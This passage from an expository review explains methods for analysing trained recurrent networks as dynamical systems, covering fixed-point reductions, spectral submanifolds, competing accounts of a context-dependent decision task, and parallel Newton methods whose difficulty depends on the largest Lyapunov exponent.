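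A description with the right number of pieces may still put the fixed points in the wrong places. The reduced networks placed about 99 per cent of the fixed points close to their true positions for the three-scroll system, but only 81 per cent for the five-scroll system and 22 per cent for the Dadras system. The original, larger Dadras networks had already misplaced some fixed points, and reduction can't correct those errors.

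Three separate one-bit memories would together form a cube of memories and saddles. In the three-bit memory task, successful reduced networks had all eight memories but only about 41 per cent of the cube's saddles. The missing saddles are not necessarily errors, because a network can store three bits with a different set of saddles.

The fixed points also don't determine how many regions a system needs. The simplest description of the Dadras system that Tamura and Tanaka show has six regions for five fixed points, and the sixth region only guides the motion between the others.

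Listing the possible reductions took a median of 0.2 seconds for P = 10 and 10.2 seconds for P = 14. If the time kept growing at that rate, P = 30 would take more than two years, so larger networks would need a search that skips most of the possibilities.

### Curved surfaces through a fixed point

Instead of adding more linear systems, one can add curvature to a single one. Near the saddle in the two-variable worked example, the state soon approaches the growing mode, x₂ = 0.366 x₁. The linear system keeps the state on this straight line, but in the full system the path bends. Suppose that it follows the curve

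x₂ = a x₁ + b x₁³

The even powers are absent because reversing the signs of x₁ and x₂ leaves the equations unchanged. For the state to stay on the curve, the velocities must satisfy dx₂/dt = (a + 3b x₁²) dx₁/dt. Inserting dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²) x₂ and dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂ and matching powers of x₁ gives

a² + a = ½, so a = 0.366

(4a + 1) b = a², so b = 0.054

The two-variable system then reduces to one equation along the curve:

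dx₁/dt ≈ 0.366 x₁ − 0.312 x₁³

This uses only derivatives at the saddle, yet it predicts attractors at x₁ = ±1.08, close to the true values of ±1. For the trajectory that the earlier example followed, starting at x₁ = 0.01, the results are:

| Time | Linear system | Cubic equation | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.062 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 15 | 2.4 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
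| 20 | 15 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

The curve is an example of a spectral submanifold, which Marraffa and colleagues used for their analyses. A spectral submanifold is the smoothest surface that is tangent to the directions of the chosen modes at a fixed point and that trajectories on it never leave. Other, less smooth surfaces can also have these last two properties. In the system dx/dt = −x, dy/dt = −3.5y, for instance, every curve y = C x^3.5 is tangent to the x-axis at zero, and trajectories that start on the curve stay on it. The curve's fourth derivative becomes infinite at zero unless C = 0, so the spectral submanifold is the x-axis.

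The construction fails at a resonance, where a sum of chosen eigenvalues equals an eigenvalue outside the chosen set. The factor 4a + 1 in the calculation of b is three times the growing eigenvalue minus the decaying one. At a resonance, the corresponding factor is zero and we can't solve for the coefficient.

Marraffa and colleagues used a program called SSMLearn to fit two polynomials to simulated trajectories, one for the shape of the surface and one for the motion on it, instead of calculating the coefficients from derivatives. In principle, the same method would work on recordings from a system with unknown equations, though they say neural data would first need a suitable noise model.

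### Two accounts of one decision

A well-known test case comes from *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, which Valerio Mante, David Sussillo, Krishna Shenoy and William Newsome published in 2013. Monkeys watched moving coloured dots and judged either their direction of motion or their colour, depending on a cue. The researchers recorded from neurons in and around the frontal eye field and trained a recurrent network on an equivalent task. The network received two pieces of sensory evidence, each positive or negative, and a context input. Its output had to match the sign of the evidence that the context selected.

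In the original account, each context has its own line attractor, a curve of slow points between two stable fixed points, one for each choice. The two line attractors never exist at the same time. Sensory input pushes the state off the curve, and when the state returns, it has moved towards one of the choices. The leading left eigenvector, which the 2013 paper calls the selection vector, determines how far each input moves the state along the curve. This vector overlaps strongly with the relevant input and is nearly perpendicular to the irrelevant one. Smith and colleagues also found this arrangement in their signal-adding networks.

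Marraffa, Mante and colleagues analysed a 100-unit network for the same task. In their account, the network's state moves slowly along one curve towards a stable fixed point until the evidence arrives. An unstable point on the curve then separates the basins of the two choices, and the evidence decides the choice by moving this point. Researchers disagree about whether such slow points justify a linear analysis, but both accounts reduce 100 variables to motion along one curve.

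The new account matches the simulations closely. With evidence present, the researchers fitted fifth-order polynomials to the curve and to the motion along it. The average distance between the simulated trajectories and the curve was about 0.007, and the normalised error of the predicted trajectories was about 0.03. Without evidence, both values were about 0.05.

It also explains the effect of context without a selection vector. Marraffa and colleagues gave the network strong evidence of opposite signs, −0.15 and 0.15, and gradually changed one context input into the other. The dividing point moved along the curve, and the choice the network reached from states near zero switched halfway. When they varied only the irrelevant evidence, the motion along the curve hardly changed.

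The change from one stable point in the middle to an unstable divider is complicated. As the relevant evidence went from negative to positive, pairs of fixed points appeared or disappeared four times, all at evidence values between −0.015 and 0.020. The weakest evidence in training, ±0.009, lies inside this range, so a single dividing point may not describe the hardest trials. The curve persisted throughout, but one polynomial model could not cover the full range of evidence because the fixed point it was expanded around did not exist at every evidence value.

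The analysis holds the evidence constant and adds noise only before the evidence arrives. It therefore explains how steady evidence leads to a choice, even in the earlier case where the push along the curve pointed the wrong way. It tells us less about how the network would add up evidence that changes from moment to moment, which a line attractor explains directly. Testing the network with brief pulses of evidence at different times could help distinguish between these accounts.

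### Oscillations, and the limits of the surface method

The eigenvalues at an unstable fixed point don't give the amplitude of the oscillation that develops around it, but a nonlinear model on a curved surface through that point can. Marraffa and colleagues studied a 100-unit sine-wave generator whose central fixed point had one complex pair of eigenvalues with growing modes. On the two-dimensional surface tangent to that pair's eigenspace, a polynomial model of order six had a single attracting cycle. For a target of 1.9 Hz, the model oscillated at 1.92 Hz and the full network at 1.91 Hz.

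The normalised trajectory error was nevertheless about 0.5, far larger than in the decision network. Part of this error may come from timing, since two oscillations that differ by 0.01 Hz are a quarter of a cycle apart after 25 seconds. The model is therefore more reliable for the shape and frequency of the oscillation than for the state at a given moment.

How much the method can simplify a larger network depends on the task. Marraffa and colleagues describe the potential as "virtually unlimited", because the surface typically has only one or two dimensions whatever the size of the network. But the number of polynomial terms grows quickly with the number of dimensions. A polynomial of order five has 20 terms besides the constant if it has two variables, and about 3.5 million if it has 50. Networks with many slow modes or high-dimensional chaos would need polynomials in many variables, and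 the three networks in the paper had neither. The method also needs at least one known fixed point and a clear gap between the modes on the surface and the faster ones it leaves out.

### Linearising a whole trajectory

Parallel Newton methods don't need a fixed point. Engineers developed them to speed up recurrent networks, which normally compute each state only after the previous one and so leave most of a graphics processor's capacity unused. In *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation*, Gonzalez (2026) traces the modern form to two papers from 2023, although most of its components are decades older.

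The method starts by guessing all T states at once. If g(t) is the guess for step t, a better guess n(t) follows from linearising the update around each guessed state:

n(t+1) = F(g(t)) + A(g(t)) [n(t) − g(t)]

The starting state is known, so n(0) = h(0). The new trajectory then becomes the next guess, and the procedure repeats until the states stop changing. Unlike the switching system, this method keeps the constant term, so g(t) can be any state.

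Each repetition is fast because all the Jacobians are available at once and the equation for n is linear. Two consecutive linear steps combine into one linear step, so a computer with enough processors can combine neighbouring pairs simultaneously, then pairs of pairs, and so on. A trajectory of 1,000 steps takes about ten rounds of combining.

How quickly the guesses improve depends on how errors travel along the trajectory. With one variable, let E(t) be the error of the old guess and e(t) the error of the new one. Expanding F to second order gives

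e(t+1) ≈ A e(t) − ½ F″ E(t)²

The last term is the curvature that each linearisation ignores. It shrinks rapidly as the guess improves. In a linear network it is zero, so one repetition is enough. The first term carries errors forward from earlier steps. If these errors decay, every part of the trajectory can improve at the same time, but if they grow, a tiny early error makes the rest of the trajectory badly wrong.

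The method still reaches the right answer within T repetitions, where T is the number of states to compute, because the starting state is exact and each repetition makes the next state exact. If it needs all T repetitions, it is no faster than running the network normally.

### The sign of the largest Lyapunov exponent

Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models*, connected the difficulty of the problem to the largest Lyapunov exponent λ, the long-run rate at which small deviations grow. They measured how far a guessed trajectory is from obeying the update by

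L = ½ Σₜ |g(t+1) − F(g(t))|²

This is to a whole trajectory what q is to a single state: zero only for the true trajectory, and positive otherwise. A number μ describes how flat L can be, because the squared gradient of L is always at least 2μL. If μ is tiny, L can be nearly flat far from the solution. The researchers proved that

(1/a) (e^λ − 1) / (e^(λT) − 1) ≤ √μ ≤ (1/b) e^(−λ(T−1))

and that √μ is never above 1. The constants a and b allow products of Jacobians to grow temporarily more or less than λ implies, as they can when the matrices are non-normal.

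With a = b = 1 and 1,000 steps, √μ is at least 0.095 for λ = −0.1 and at most 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ for λ = +0.1. The problem is therefore well conditioned when the exponent is negative, meaning that a small L guarantees a small error, and extremely badly conditioned when it is positive. In a chaotic network, a trajectory that starts slightly wrong and then follows the update perfectly has a tiny L, but its later states are completely different from the true ones.

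Networks with long memories fall between these cases. At λ = −0.001, a time constant of 1,000 steps, the lower bound is 0.0016, and at λ = 0 it is 1/T, or 0.001. The slow modes that help a network store information therefore make this problem harder, but far less than chaos does.

The theorem assumes that the same λ, a and b apply to every possible guess, not only to the true trajectory. A network that is stable on its attractor but chaotic elsewhere violates this assumption, so a poor initial guess could cause problems even if the measured exponent is negative.

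The experiments agree with the theory. Gonzalez and colleagues varied the strength of the connections in random networks like those Engelken and colleagues studied. For sequences of 1,000 steps, the number of repetitions rose sharply where λ crossed zero. On a modern graphics processor, the method was about ten times faster than running the network step by step when λ was negative, and about ten times slower when it was positive.

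They also tested nine chaotic systems over 30,000 steps. For each one, they built an observer, a second system that uses partial measurements of the first to reconstruct its full state. The observers were stable even though the original systems were chaotic. Four of the nine are shown here:

| System | λ, original | λ, observer | Repetitions, original | Repetitions, observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
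| Lorenz | 1.02 | −6.28 | 30,000 | 3 |
| Rössler | 0.01 | −0.07 | 29,288 | 7 |
| Nosé–Hoover | 0.02 | −0.13 | 29,765 | 3 |
| Chua's circuit | 0.02 | −1.37 | 697 | 14 |

Across all nine, the observers needed 2 to 14 repetitions and the chaotic systems 697 to 30,000. The sign of λ separates the two groups, but its size poorly predicts the number of repetitions within each group. Chua's circuit and the Nosé–Hoover system have the same rounded exponent, yet one needed over 40 times as many repetitions as the other.

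The method can work on a system that is unstable in some regions. In a simulation of a particle that moves randomly between two valleys, nearby states separate on the ridge but converge in the valleys, where the particle spends most of its time. The exponent was −0.0145, and the number of repetitions grew more slowly than the length of the trajectory. Earlier work started from a guess of zero at every step. In this system zero is on the ridge, so a guess inside the valleys might work better.

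Memory use also limits the method, because it needs a Jacobian for every step. For 1,000 steps of a 1,000-unit network, the Jacobians take up 4 gigabytes. Gonzalez reduced this by a factor of N, the number of units, by using approximate Jacobians, such as ones with only the diagonal entries. Each repetition then takes less computation, but the method usually needs more repetitions.

The result is an accurate linear description of one trajectory, with a separate matrix for every step. These matrices show how small disturbances grow or fade along that trajectory, including during a decision that ends long before the network settles. They don't show which other attractors exist or what the network would do with a different input. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest viewing a stable network as a stack of linear systems, one for each repetition, whose number grows only as the logarithm of T. Each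 layer still has a different matrix at every step, so an analyst would have to find a pattern among thousands of matrices to explain how the network performs its task.
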